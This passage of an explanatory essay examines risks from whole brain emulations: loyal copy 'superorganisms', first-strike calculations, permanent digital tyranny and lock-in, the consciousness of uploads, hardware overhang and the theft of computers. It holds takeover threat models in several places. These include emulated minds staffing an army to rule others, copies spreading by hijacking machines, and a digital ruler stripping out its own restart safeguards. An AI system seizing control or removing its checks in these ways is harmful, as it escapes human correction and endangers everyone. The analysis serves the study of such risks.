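It is not obvious that anyone would accept deletion. Shulman cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, which a copy could preserve. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. Shulman admits that the question was about a person's successor, not copies that exist side by side. Others might dislike deletion but accept it for a cause. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

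A survey about a thought experiment is weak evidence of what people would do when the computer running them was about to stop. But the argument doesn't require many people to accept being shut down. If testing found one capable person whose copies always accepted it, her employer could make as many copies as the hardware allowed. She might even want to strengthen this willingness, because if she cares equally about two future copies of herself, she has a reason to make each care about the other as much as about itself.

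### How restoring a copy prevents value drift

The same technique could make loyalty last. Every copy of a saved state begins with the same motives, so the superorganism could test some copies exhaustively, put them in staged situations where betrayal would benefit them, inspect their software directly, and then use the saved state that passed. Copies might still change as they gained different experiences, so they would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by new copies of the tested state.

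For example, a police officer who works in one district for ten years may make friends there, take bribes or come to doubt the law. If her employer replaced her with the same saved state after every shift, none of this could build up. She would also lose everything she had learned about the district, unless the previous copy left her notes. Those notes could change her views, so the superorganism would have to choose between ignorance and some risk of drift. Identical copies would also share weaknesses, so an argument or a trick that turned one officer against her superiors would probably work on all the others.

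### How such groups would spread

Shulman thinks these advantages would let superorganisms outbid other emulations for computers and dominate an unregulated market. National bans on them would be as fragile as national limits on copying. A country that gained a large enough lead by allowing them might be able to disarm everyone else.

Groups of copies might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. For a citizen who cares about her own survival, attacking means a 90 per cent chance of death. If she gives death a value of zero, victory would have to make the rest of her life more than ten times as good as it would have been in peace. Hardly any victory could make it that much better, so the threat of retaliation deters her.

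A superorganism would see the same losses differently, because its members already accept deletion as part of ordinary work. It would shrink to a tenth of its size but gain the other power's land, energy and materials. If it could double its hardware every month, it would return to its original size in less than three and a half months. Other copies with the same aims would replace those killed in the retaliation.

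Deterrence could still work if retaliation threatened the whole superorganism, for instance by destroying all its computers and saved states. It would also work if the first strike seemed too likely to fail. If two equal powers fought and the winner took everything, an attacker with a 40 per cent chance of success would end up with 80 per cent of its present resources on average, so even a superorganism with no concern for its members would do better to wait. Shulman's example assumes that the strike always succeeds, but a rival could make success less certain by hiding backup copies in many places.

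The contrast with human states is also smaller than the example suggests. Most of the people who die in wars are not the leaders who start them, so a dictator who expected to survive in a bunker might already accept 90 per cent casualties. But a human dictator needs generals and soldiers to carry out the attack, and some may refuse if they expect to die. A superorganism's soldiers would not have that reason to disobey.

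### A permanent tyranny or an enforceable treaty

Shulman writes that a government could copy a saved state of a loyal emulation billions of times to staff its army, police and bureaucracy, with perhaps one official for every other resident. These officials could serve almost any purpose. They could stop people from developing weapons of mass destruction, enforce limits on copying and altering emulations, or uphold a liberal democratic constitution, but they could also run an appalling tyranny that never ended.

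Superorganisms could also make treaties that states today would struggle to enforce. Suppose two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies of a different person, want to ban a dangerous weapon. Neither wants the other's inspectors in its military bases, because an inspector checking for the weapon would also learn where the defences are weak. Under Shulman's proposal, copies from both sides would form a joint team, running on a program whose code both sides could inspect. The team would examine a base through shared cameras and sensors. Each member could raise the alarm independently if it found a violation, but all messages would be public and very short, to prevent hidden codes. Afterwards the states would restore the team from a copy saved before the inspection, so it would forget what it had seen.

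If enough states joined, the inspectors could monitor the whole world and the treaty would become a singleton. That could prevent the competition that threatens wages, human values and perhaps the resources of space. Each side would have to trust the computers as well as the program, since whoever owned the hardware might tamper with it, and believe that no base had been kept off the list. The treaty would also be an agreement between the lineages in power, so two superorganisms could keep the peace with each other and still agree to give biological humans nothing.

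Shulman concludes that superorganisms would make it easier to form a singleton, which raises the risk that a singleton with bad values takes over but lowers the risk from unrestrained competition. He does not estimate the size of either effect, so it is unclear whether the total risk would rise or fall. If a singleton formed only after a long period of competition, the emulations that formed it might already have inhuman values. He therefore suggests selecting and testing the first emulations carefully and encouraging benevolent characters in them, so that any superorganism that grew from them would have goals humans could accept.

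### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias in October 2011 that history suggests shared values get harder to maintain as groups grow. The parts of one brain have more unified values than a family or a species, and a team or a firm is more united than a nation. Shulman could respond that no team in history has consisted of exact copies, and that trillions of genetically near-identical cells cooperate in a body. Even so, bodies have remained fairly small, and Hanson sees no reason to expect a body that covers the world.

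Hanson also doubts that shared values would produce as much coordination as Shulman expects. Two generals who want the same victory can still disagree about where to attack because they have seen different reports. Hanson reads Shulman as treating values like a small file that a large mind could easily store in all its parts. He replies that values may be impossible to separate from everything else a mind learns. As different parts of an organisation adapt to local conditions, their values may change along with their skills, and detecting and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

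Restoring every copy from one saved state would remove differences in their values, but it would also hinder innovation. If one copy spends ten years learning surgery and another spends ten years learning tax law, there may be no way to merge them into a single mind that knows both. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at surgery than the surgeon. A superorganism could keep a separate saved state for each specialist, and Shulman's method for longer jobs already involves saving copies after they have learned something. But each specialist would have lived through years of different experiences before being saved, and those experiences might make its values drift. A superorganism that relied more on specialists would therefore have to put more resources into testing their loyalty.

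A reader commenting on Hanson's post suggested that the members would not need to agree about everything, as long as most of them valued the needs of the group, as expressed by a particular chain of command, above their own lives. A surgeon and a tax lawyer could then have different tastes and opinions and still obey the same commander. This would make unity much easier to achieve, though the members' obedience could drift too.

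Hanson thinks extreme loyalty would probably make minds worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly, because genes and culture have long been adapting people to work in loyal teams. This is a reasonable guess about small changes to ordinary teamwork. It is weaker for accepting deletion in favour of a copy, because our ancestors never had that option and so evolution could not have adapted them to it.

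His preferred alternative, contracts and property, would take fewer resources. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft and enslavement by other lineages, and once courts existed, applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little more. This is a good answer to Shulman's claims about productivity, but it does not deal with the first strike, because a contract restrains two armed powers only to the extent that something can punish the one that breaks it.

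Hanson accepts that workers in the same trade might all be copies of one highly trained emulation and would find it somewhat easier to cooperate. He concludes that organisations might become larger than today's, but not large enough to include everyone. If he is right, evolution would not turn the whole population into one superorganism. But a group that made up a small share of all emulations could still take over and rule the rest if it staffed the army.

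### Whether trade would be more attractive than conquest

A more general objection is that advanced minds would trade with each other instead of fighting. War destroys the things the winner wants, and a conquered population may work badly. Fast growth strengthens this objection. If an economy doubles every month, capturing an undamaged neighbour of equal size gains it no more than a month of peace would, so risking everything on a war would usually be foolish.

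Growth at that speed could not last long on one planet, since an economy that doubled every month would grow about a billionfold in thirty months. Once land and energy became scarce, a month of peaceful growth would no longer gain a group as much as it could win by war. A superorganism would also need less cooperation from its victims than a human conqueror does, because it could delete the emulations on a captured computer and run its own members there.

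Fast growth also makes it dangerous to trust a rival that is slightly ahead. A country with a ten-month lead would have an economy about a thousand times as large as its neighbour's. It would gain little by conquering the neighbour, but doing so would take almost none of its resources, and it might want to act before the neighbour developed a weapon that could hurt it. The neighbour might foresee this and attack while it still had a chance. Trade therefore offers the most protection while the powers are roughly equal and still growing, and less once one has a large lead or little room for growth remains.

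### Rulers who do not need successors

A group that takes power may not be able to keep it forever. In an extract from "The Totalitarian Threat" on Econlib (2005), Caplan points out that totalitarian regimes have been short-lived. Military defeat ended Hitler's after less than thirteen years. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan wonders whether such regimes are bound to fail or whether their opponents have been lucky. He thinks how long they last depends mainly on succession, and that contact with freer countries can weaken a future leader's belief in the system.

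Past totalitarian regimes ended because of succession or because of foreign enemies and foreign examples. An emulated dictator could remove the first cause, since he would not age and his officials could restore him if someone destroyed the running copy. A world government would remove the second. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* connects this possibility to the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia", which he counts as an existential risk even though humanity survives. Caplan writes on Econlib (2008) that a world totalitarian order is probably more likely than most people think to emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more.

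Formation Research, which studies how to prevent lock-in, treats an emulated malevolent ruler as one of the main ways lock-in could happen. Lock-in is a state in which one set of values or rulers is practically impossible to change. In North Korea, each new leader has differed in personality, health and competence. A digital ruler could avoid even this variation through error correction. If each stored bit has a one in a million chance of being corrupted between checks, the regime could keep three copies in separate places and trust whichever value at least two of them share. The chance of an error in that bit would then fall to about three in a trillion, and more copies would reduce it further. Formation Research follows *AGI and Lock-In*, in which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution protected in this way could last until a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action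 interrupted it.

Even if an emulated dictator's file were preserved perfectly, he could still change while running, because emulations learn. After a few centuries of subjective time, he might have changed all his views or gone mad. He could prevent this by restoring an earlier version of himself every year, but the current version would be deleted each time, and the restored one would depend on advisers to tell him what had happened. A dictator who seized power out of self-interest might refuse to do this. If he ran several copies instead, each might think that it should be in charge. The most durable regime would probably be one whose ruler and officials already thought like members of a superorganism.

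In 2002 Bostrom described a less personal form of lock-in, in which a religious or ecological movement might come to dominate the world, use surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt, and then hold back progress permanently. Emulated officials restored from saved states would be well suited to keeping such a government in power, even if humans remained in charge. The same officials could also protect a constitution that let people vote for change, so a stable government is dangerous mainly when nobody can correct its mistakes.

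Formation Research suggests making digital rulers less permanent by adding random errors as the system runs, limiting what it can do, making it wear out, or forcing it to restart regularly so that others have a chance to take over. The errors would also make the system worse at useful work. Restarting would help only if somebody else held power during the interruption, because a ruler who returned from a saved state to a loyal staff would be more stable than before. Formation Research says that a built-in restart fails against a system that can change its own architecture. A ruler that controlled its own computers could remove the other safeguards too, so people would have to install them before any emulation could stop them, and keep control of the hardware.

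## Whether a future with emulations and no biological humans would be a catastrophe

Suppose that emulation arrives peacefully, and that life in software proves longer and more comfortable than life in a body. Over a century or so, everyone chooses to upload. Scanning destroys the biological brain, so in the end only emulations remain. They still have marriages, courts and scientific journals, and their civilisation eventually spreads to other stars. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda about AI and human survival, raises the question of whether humanity should then count as extinct.

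Whether a future with emulations and no biological humans would be a catastrophe depends on whether emulations are conscious, whether people survive being uploaded, and whether biological humanity is valuable in its own right. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe does not settle the matter.

### Whether emulations would have experiences

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *p zombie universe another x risk*, describes a future in which the galaxy fills with emulations that behave like happy people but have no conscious experience. The essay calls this "consensual extinction" and counts it as an existential catastrophe. A commenter points out that someone who cares only about preventing suffering might welcome this future, but on most other views it would be about as bad as everyone dying.

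The best-known argument that emulations would be conscious comes from the philosopher Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*. He assumes that engineers can build an artificial part that responds to every input exactly as a given neuron does, and imagines them replacing a woman's neurons with such parts one at a time. She behaves as she would have without the replacements and keeps saying that she is conscious. By the end she has no biological neurons left, and her consciousness has either vanished at some step, faded gradually, or stayed.

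Chalmers imagines replacing a woman's neurons one by one with artificial parts that do the same job. If her consciousness vanished suddenly, then replacing a single neuron, or even a piece of one, would have ended it. If it faded gradually, then at some point she might have seen only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset, without noticing the loss. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe. He concludes that she would stay conscious, and that consciousness therefore depends on how the brain's parts are organised, which a good enough emulation would preserve.

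The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question. Anyone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue already expects it to fade, and a person's experience can change without her noticing. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, compares the woman to someone with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies every name she forgets. If the patient did not know about the assistant, she would never discover how much she had lost. Block's objection shows that the argument is not a proof, but his side must still defend a strange possibility, in which a person reasons normally about everything except what she is experiencing.

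Other critics deny that the artificial parts could behave identically. The neuroscientist Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and he gives examples of how closely the brain's signalling depends on its chemistry. Nitric oxide carries signals by diffusing through cell membranes, so artificial neurons would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from damaging by-products of their metabolism. If the parts behave differently, the woman's behaviour may change too, so the argument can't assume that it stays the same.

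This is a better objection to implants than to emulations, because an emulation can simulate the gas and the metabolism along with the neurons, given enough computing power. Seth answers that digital computers only approximate continuous processes. But Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, point out that a weather model still captures how hurricanes form and how large they grow, even after its forecast for a particular day goes wrong. Similarly, an emulation need not have exactly the thoughts its original would have had, as long as it thinks as she does. Critics would have to show that consciousness depends on something the approximation leaves out, and Klatzmann and Doerig find little evidence so far that any uniquely biological feature is crucial.

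A different objection comes from integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, whatever the system as a whole does. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small networks that give the same outputs and step through equivalent sequences of states but, according to the theory, would not have the same experiences because their internal causal structures differ. An ordinary computer's physical structure is very different from a brain's, even when the computer is running an emulation of one. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that two leading proponents of the theory, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, conclude that a computer running a flawless simulation of a brain would not be conscious.

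If integrated information theory is right, the choice of hardware could decide whether the future contains any experience. In Chalmers's scenario, engineers replace each of a woman's neurons with a silicon circuit or use a radio link to have an outside computer do its work. According to the theory, circuits wired like neurons might keep her conscious, but the computer would not. A civilisation of emulations could therefore stop having experiences if it moved to cheaper processors, even though its members would go on saying the same things.

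A common argument against conscious emulations is that simulated water is not wet. Chalmers replies that a simulated computer is still a computer, so some properties carry over. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) argue that calling a system a simulation does not settle whether it is conscious. If consciousness depends on a system's internal causal organisation, they argue, a program that really has that organisation will be conscious, and anyone who disagrees must say what is missing. Matching behaviour is not enough to pass their test. A giant table listing the right response to every input would fail because nothing inside it works as a mind does. An emulation has a better chance of passing because it reproduces a brain's internal causes. Integrated information theory offers an account of what would be missing, but the theory is heavily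 disputed.

In an expert survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), most participants thought conscious computer systems were possible in principle. Some philosophers remain certain they are not. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) treats consciousness as a basic feature of reality tied to living matter and calls uploading incoherent. That is a minority view, but no theory of consciousness is well enough supported to rule it out.

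### Why an emulation's own testimony proves little

Asking emulations whether they are conscious would not settle the question, because a faithful copy of someone who says she is conscious will say so too, whether or not it is. A respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, noted that the same problem applies to opinions about uploading. An emulation of an enthusiast would call the procedure a success, while an emulation of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn that it was an emulation.

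An emulation that claimed to be conscious would not be lying. As Agar explains, if challenged, it would perform the machine equivalent of introspection and become convinced that it was conscious. It would do this whether or not it felt anything.

Klatzmann and Doerig show that the difficulty extends to human patients. Surgeons recently placed electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient, who then reported seeing simple shapes or flashes. Everybody believes the patient, but if living tissue mattered for consciousness without affecting how a brain processes information, the patient might have reported seeing while experiencing nothing, and no experiment could reveal it. Biological views become testable when they claim that living tissue does something computers cannot. Researchers could then look for people in whom that process has stopped and check whether experience has stopped too.

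Studying human brains is therefore more likely to lead to progress than building more convincing emulations. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) makes this point in defence of integrated information theory, but functionalists could accept it too.

Chalmers expects that once friends and relatives have had part of their brains replaced and seem unchanged, doubting that they are conscious will sound like claiming that people of another ethnicity are zombies. He is probably right about how people would react, but they would react the same way if the doubts were correct. A society could therefore upload everyone, very confident that emulations are conscious, with no better evidence than philosophers have now.

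### Personal death without catastrophe

Even if emulations are conscious, the people who uploaded might be dead. Chalmers imagines a man, Dave, whose scan leaves his brain unharmed, so that a biological BioDave and an emulated DigiDave both wake up. BioDave has Dave's body, house and marriage, and it seems natural to say that he is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. If so, a scan that destroyed Dave's brain would kill him, because destroying the brain would not turn the copy into Dave.

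Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion, that a person could survive destructive uploading. In his example, engineers replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any single month's work kills him, so he apparently survives the whole process. The engineers could do the same work in a year, an hour or a second, and it is difficult to see at what speed it would become fatal. If they did it instantly, it would be destructive uploading, so Dave would apparently survive that too.

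Both arguments have replies. Perhaps Dave survives as both successors, as a person might if surgeons put each half of her brain in a different body. Or perhaps the intermediate stages matter, as they do when sailors repair a ship plank by plank. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate to undergo a destructive scan. He is more confident about gradual replacement, which today's slice-and-photograph methods would not provide.

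Whether a person survives as an emulation matters enormously to that person, but it is a separate question from whether humanity has suffered an existential catastrophe. Everyone who was alive in 1850 has died, and humanity survived because they left descendants who inherited their languages, knowledge and unfinished projects. Emulations would inherit far more than children do, including their originals' memories. Shores (2011) argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that an emulation would drift away from its original over time. That weakens its claim to be the same person, but children differ from their parents from the start, and we still regard them as continuing humanity.

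If the pessimists are right, universal uploading would kill billions of people who expected to live, and would be one of the worst mistakes ever made. It would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, however, because conscious descendants could still achieve everything their originals had hoped for. Conversely, a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived uploading.

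### Voluntary and forced replacement

Some people would mourn biological humanity even if everyone had survived as a conscious emulation. They might value the species for itself, or value birth, ageing and life among other animals in ways that a virtual world cannot match. By Bostrom's definition, the loss of biological humanity would be an existential catastrophe only if it drastically reduced what intelligent life could become. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) raises the possibility that what matters is the long-term survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe, a standard that conscious emulations would meet.

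How the change happened would also matter. A language can disappear because its speakers prefer to teach their children another one, or because a government punishes anyone who uses it. Linguists might regret the loss equally in both cases, though only the government's actions would be a crime. Emulations that killed biological humans for their land would have committed mass murder, however well their civilisation did afterwards. The killing would also be a bad sign for that civilisation, since emulations willing to kill the species they came from for resources might treat one another no better.

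Consent is also more complicated than in the test case. A woman who uploads because her wages no longer buy food has not chosen freely. Even a rich volunteer consents because she expects to wake up as a conscious emulation, and if she doesn't, her consent does not make the outcome any better.

### Keeping a biological population as a hedge

Agar argues that a rational person would refuse to upload. If she is 80 per cent sure that computers can be conscious, there remains a 20 per cent chance that uploading is a kind of suicide. He expects that by the time uploading is possible, medicine will offer very long and healthy lives in biological bodies, so she would have a great deal to lose. *Searle's Wager*, a reply to Agar, objects that too many actions might lead to death for anyone to avoid them all. The objection succeeds against a rule forbidding every risk, however small, but Agar relies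 on the risk being substantial.

A civilisation has more reason for caution than its members do, because a mistake about consciousness would affect every emulation at once, whereas a car crash leaves most other drivers unaffected.

In a simple example, a future full of conscious emulations is worth 100, and one without any experience is worth 0. A civilisation is 90 per cent confident that emulations are conscious. It could reserve 1 per cent of its resources for a biological population, which would reduce the value of the good outcome to 99. The example ignores the value of the biological people's own lives because each person needs so much space and energy. If emulations are not conscious, the biological population has a 30 per cent chance of discovering this and changing course while a future worth 60 is still possible. That chance is worth 0.3 × 60, or 18.

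| Policy | Emulations conscious (90%) | Not conscious (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uploads | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 1% reserved for biological humans | 99 | 18 | 90.9 |

The hedge is slightly better than no hedge, and it cuts the chance of losing everything from 10 per cent to 7. It would be worth up to 2 per cent of the civilisation's resources. At 99 per cent confidence it would be worth less than 0.2 per cent, so reserving 1 per cent would not be worthwhile. All these numbers are invented, but they show that the benefit comes almost entirely from the chance to correct the mistake. If the emulations were not conscious, a biological population with no influence over them would survive in an otherwise empty universe. The hedge therefore needs people who can still change what the civilisation does and who understand consciousness well enough to know whether they should.

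A safeguard that takes fewer resources would be to store embryos and let the emulations revive humanity if they learned that they were not conscious. But the emulations would have to accept that they had never felt anything, despite all their apparent experience, and then hand over their world to the revived humans.

Keeping some people biological as a hedge would use resources, and those people would have to go on ageing and falling ill when they could have uploaded. People who doubt that emulations are conscious might gladly volunteer, but their children might not share the doubt. If a tenth of each generation uploaded and the rest only replaced themselves, about 12 per cent of the original number would remain after 20 generations. The resources needed would matter most at the beginning, while everyone shared one planet, and would become trivial once emulations had spread to other stars.

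Official doubt about whether emulations are conscious might also make it easier to mistreat them. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that the law could protect them without settling the question. Courts could treat deleting the last copy of an emulation as murder because it deprives society of irreplaceable knowledge and experience. That might work well in a society of humans and emulations, but it gives no reassurance about a future with only emulations, because if none of them is conscious, nobody is left to be deprived.

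A commenter on the forum essay replies that we are already uncertain whether animals, and perhaps even plants, are conscious. Chalmers adds that nobody understands how neurons produce experience either, so silicon is no more mysterious. These are good reasons not to single out emulations for scepticism. Still, each of us has stronger grounds for believing that other people are conscious, because they share both our biology and our mental organisation. An emulation shares only the organisation, and the dispute is about whether that is enough. Doubts about fish are a reason to treat fish carefully, but doubts about emulations matter more here because this scenario leaves the whole future to emulations.

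## How hardware, scanning and computer security affect the danger

People would have time to prepare for more emulations if the first were a single slow one in a government laboratory, but not if a million fast ones were running a month after the first success. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the risk probably depends on the order in which the necessary research succeeds. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while computers are slower, because its effects would be more gradual. They also think the risk depends heavily on whether people can protect their computers from thieves.

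### Why a late start would be more sudden

Suppose scientists have a detailed brain scan and enough neuroscience to turn it into a working program, but the cheapest computer that can run the program at human speed costs a billion dollars. Only a few governments and companies could afford one emulation each. After ten doublings of computing per dollar, a billion dollars would buy enough computing to run 1,024 emulations, at about a million dollars each. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, this would take 20 years, and people could use the time to watch how emulations behaved and write laws about them.

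Now suppose the billion-dollar computer exists, but neuroscientists need another 20 years to make sense of the scan, and computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime. When the program first works, a billion dollars buys about a thousand emulations, or fewer that run much faster. This is the emulation version of a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines as a situation in which enough computing power to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them is ready.

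An overhang makes a small lead more valuable. If two billion-dollar projects were a year apart and both had been waiting for affordable computers, the leader would get little more than one person-year of work from its emulation before its rival caught up. If both had been waiting for neuroscience instead, the leader would get more than a thousand person-years.

The argument began as one about AI. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) summarises a talk Sandberg gave with Shulman on what happens if writing the software is harder than building the hardware. Some research takes a long time however many people work on it, because each experiment depends on the results of the last. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 researchers could do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten. Computers would improve during the wait, so a late breakthrough would have more sudden effects. Society would be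 unprepared, there would be little time to make the new minds safe, and whoever was ahead would be tempted to neglect safety to keep their lead. He added that emulation would carry the same danger if the neuroscience held it up.

He also saw that preparing would be hard. After decades of disappointing results, few people would pay to maintain protections against a success that seemed unlikely. Slowing the improvement of computers would reduce the overhang, but he asked who would want to do that.

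Delay increases the overhang only while computing keeps getting cheaper. Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised the possibility that chips might stop improving before neuroscience was ready. According to notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), he thought engineers would probably find other ways to improve computers, since a working brain already fits inside a human head.

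A slow start caused by limited hardware might also speed up if, as Hanson expected, large gains in efficiency came easily. A thousandfold gain would equal about ten doublings of computing per dollar. If it took two years, the 20 years of preparation would shrink to two. People would still have more warning than in an overhang, because the inefficient version would have to run first.

### Sandberg's model of which ingredient comes last

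Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate when emulation might arrive and what would hold it up. A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain quantities at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results are spread. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible histories, with the arrival date in each given by

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

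To get the hardware date, he drew at random the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on detailed models of neurons' electrical activity. He also drew a budget between a million and a billion dollars, and a curve for the future price of computing that was fitted to historical data and eventually levels off. The hardware date is when the budget is first enough to buy the computing needed to run one brain at human speed. For the scanning and neuroscience dates, he assumed that serious work would begin within the next 30 years. Scanning would take about a decade from then, give or take a decade. The spread for neuroscience was much wider, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

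In one such history, research might begin in 2030, scanning succeed in 2042, computers become affordable in 2048 and neuroscience succeed in 2055, which is when emulation would arrive. If computing per dollar had doubled every two years since 2048, the same budget would then pay for about 11 emulations.

Among the histories in which emulation arrived, a quarter had it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. In a fifth of all the histories, computers never became powerful enough for emulation. Sandberg also tried an older set of computing data, and a curve that keeps rising exponentially.

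| Computing data and curve | Median arrival | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2064 | 56% | 8% | 35% |
| Older data, levelling off | 2059 | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Steady exponential | 2115 | Usually | Seldom | Seldom |

Sandberg measured the overhang by how many emulations a million dollars would run when emulation first became possible. He chose that sum because he thought an emulation costing about that much could compete economically with a human. When hardware was the last requirement to be met, the number was between a thousandth and one, because the project could only just afford to run an emulation. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the number was most often below a thousand, but he put the top quarter of cases at several billion and the top tenth at 10¹⁶. These extreme cases arose when the brain proved unexpectedly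 simple and the breakthrough came late, and he said it was unclear how plausible they were.

The amount of warning also differed. If hardware came last, researchers would run emulations of small animals years before they could afford a human one, so everyone could see it coming. If neuroscience came last, success could come suddenly in a field that most people had stopped watching. Energy use would reinforce the difference. Many early emulations would need far more power than a living brain, and in some histories a single emulation would need more than the world's electricity supply, but late ones could run on very little.

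Early arrivals were not always gradual. Emulation tended to arrive earlier in histories where scanning or neuroscience came last than in those where hardware did. If a brain needs little computing, the computers are ready long before the scanning and neuroscience, and even an emulation in the 2040s could arrive with a large overhang of spare computing power. For any given computing requirement, though, an earlier success leaves less to spare, and the case for haste rests on that comparison.

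Depending on the curve, hardware comes last in anywhere from about a third to a large majority of histories, and the median date moves by half a century. Sandberg concluded that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically", but that is hard to accept when the question is safety. His main version is also very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range for computing per dollar in 2100 that covers 37 powers of ten. He warned readers to be very sceptical of the predictions, because they mostly combine his own guesses.

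Those guesses are now twelve years old, and his billion-dollar ceiling looks low. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a moderately detailed human emulation would need a cluster about as capable as Colossus, the data centre of the AI company xAI, if the links between chips did not slow it down. Companies have built such clusters for more than a billion dollars each, but scanning is still far behind. Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that mapping one mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. If the newer tracing tool cut the correction work by a factor of 80 across the whole brain, correction would cost roughly $90–260 million, but researchers would still have to scan the brain and understand its neurons. Hardware therefore seems less likely than it did in 2014 to be the last part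 to be ready, unless emulations need molecular detail.

The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* expected emulations, if anyone ever creates them, to arrive in the distant future or after AGI. By then there could be vast numbers of AI chips, but most would already be in use, and their owners would run emulations only if emulations were more useful than the AI they replaced. This kind of hardware overhang might not cause a population boom among emulations that had to pay for their hardware, but emulations using stolen hardware would not have to pay.

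### Whether it is safer to scan before understanding

Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, more tentatively, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, though they say this depends more on the scenario. Early scanning would put more people among the first emulations. If 1,000 scans were in storage when the emulation program first worked, 1,000 different people could start at once. If scanning came last, somebody might run thousands of copies of the first person scanned. Sandberg's model also implies that late scanning could leave a few brains as templates for many emulations.

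A varied population could be safer. If one person had an unsuspected cruelty or obsession, the others would not all share it. Rival lineages could expose one another's plots, and no single group of copies would start with control of all the work. But the variety might not last. If one of the 1,000 doubled its numbers every month and the rest did not copy themselves, it would make up half the population after ten months. Employers would have good reason to allow this if it was the best worker. Stored scans would therefore help only if something else, such as a limit on copying, preserved the variety.

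Scans may also miss details that an emulation needs, because technicians may not know which molecules to record. Today's methods destroy the brain, so nobody can go back for those details. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that even a perfect scan is useless without the rules by which neurons compute and change. An imperfect scan might remain useless even with those rules. Brains scanned too early to capture the necessary details would add nobody to the first generation of emulations, however many were scanned.

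Modellers could use general knowledge of human brains to fill the gaps, but the more they filled in, the closer the results would come to the generic emulations that Schons expects. The benefit also has to outweigh the risk of an overhang, because if scanning comes before understanding, a breakthrough in neuroscience could come late and suddenly. It would be safest to have many well-understood scans while computers were still too expensive to run more than a few emulations, but nobody can choose the pace of scanning, neuroscience and computing all at once.

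The price of scanning weakens the suggestion further. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, so imaging one at the same price per neuron would cost roughly $250–370 billion. At that price, nobody would store a thousand scans in case they became useful later. Scanning would have to become several thousand times cheaper before anyone understood the scans well enough to use them, and it is not obvious who would pay to make it cheaper without a working emulation to sell.

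### Theft of computers and of people

A criminal who hijacks computers today can use them to send spam or mine cryptocurrency, but with emulation software he could also use them to run emulations of people. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that an emulation could immediately turn extra resources into extra capacity by copying itself, so a thousand times the resources might give it a thousand times the capacity. A human billionaire would have to recruit and manage strangers to build an organisation that large, whereas an emulation's copies would share its aims and need much less managing. A stolen data centre could therefore become an army or a workforce within hours.

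The copies could also help to steal more computers. Suppose that each week every copy breaks into enough machines to run half of another copy, while defenders recover 20 per cent of all stolen machines. The number of copies then grows by 30 per cent a week, from 1,000 to a million in about six months. If defenders instead recover 60 per cent a week, the number shrinks by a tenth each week and the attack dies out. These figures are invented, but they show how a modest shift in the balance between attack and defence could determine whether an attack is a nuisance or a catastrophe.

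Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to computing power, and more likely to destabilise world politics if thieves could easily take it. Hanson's reasons for hope also depend on those rights. Courts and contracts cannot protect a retired emulation's savings if anyone can seize the machine that runs her, and she dies if she loses that machine without a backup. Groups that could lose everything overnight would have a strong reason to attack their rivals first. Eckersley raised this danger with Open Philanthropy, and it also arises with Shulman's superorganisms.

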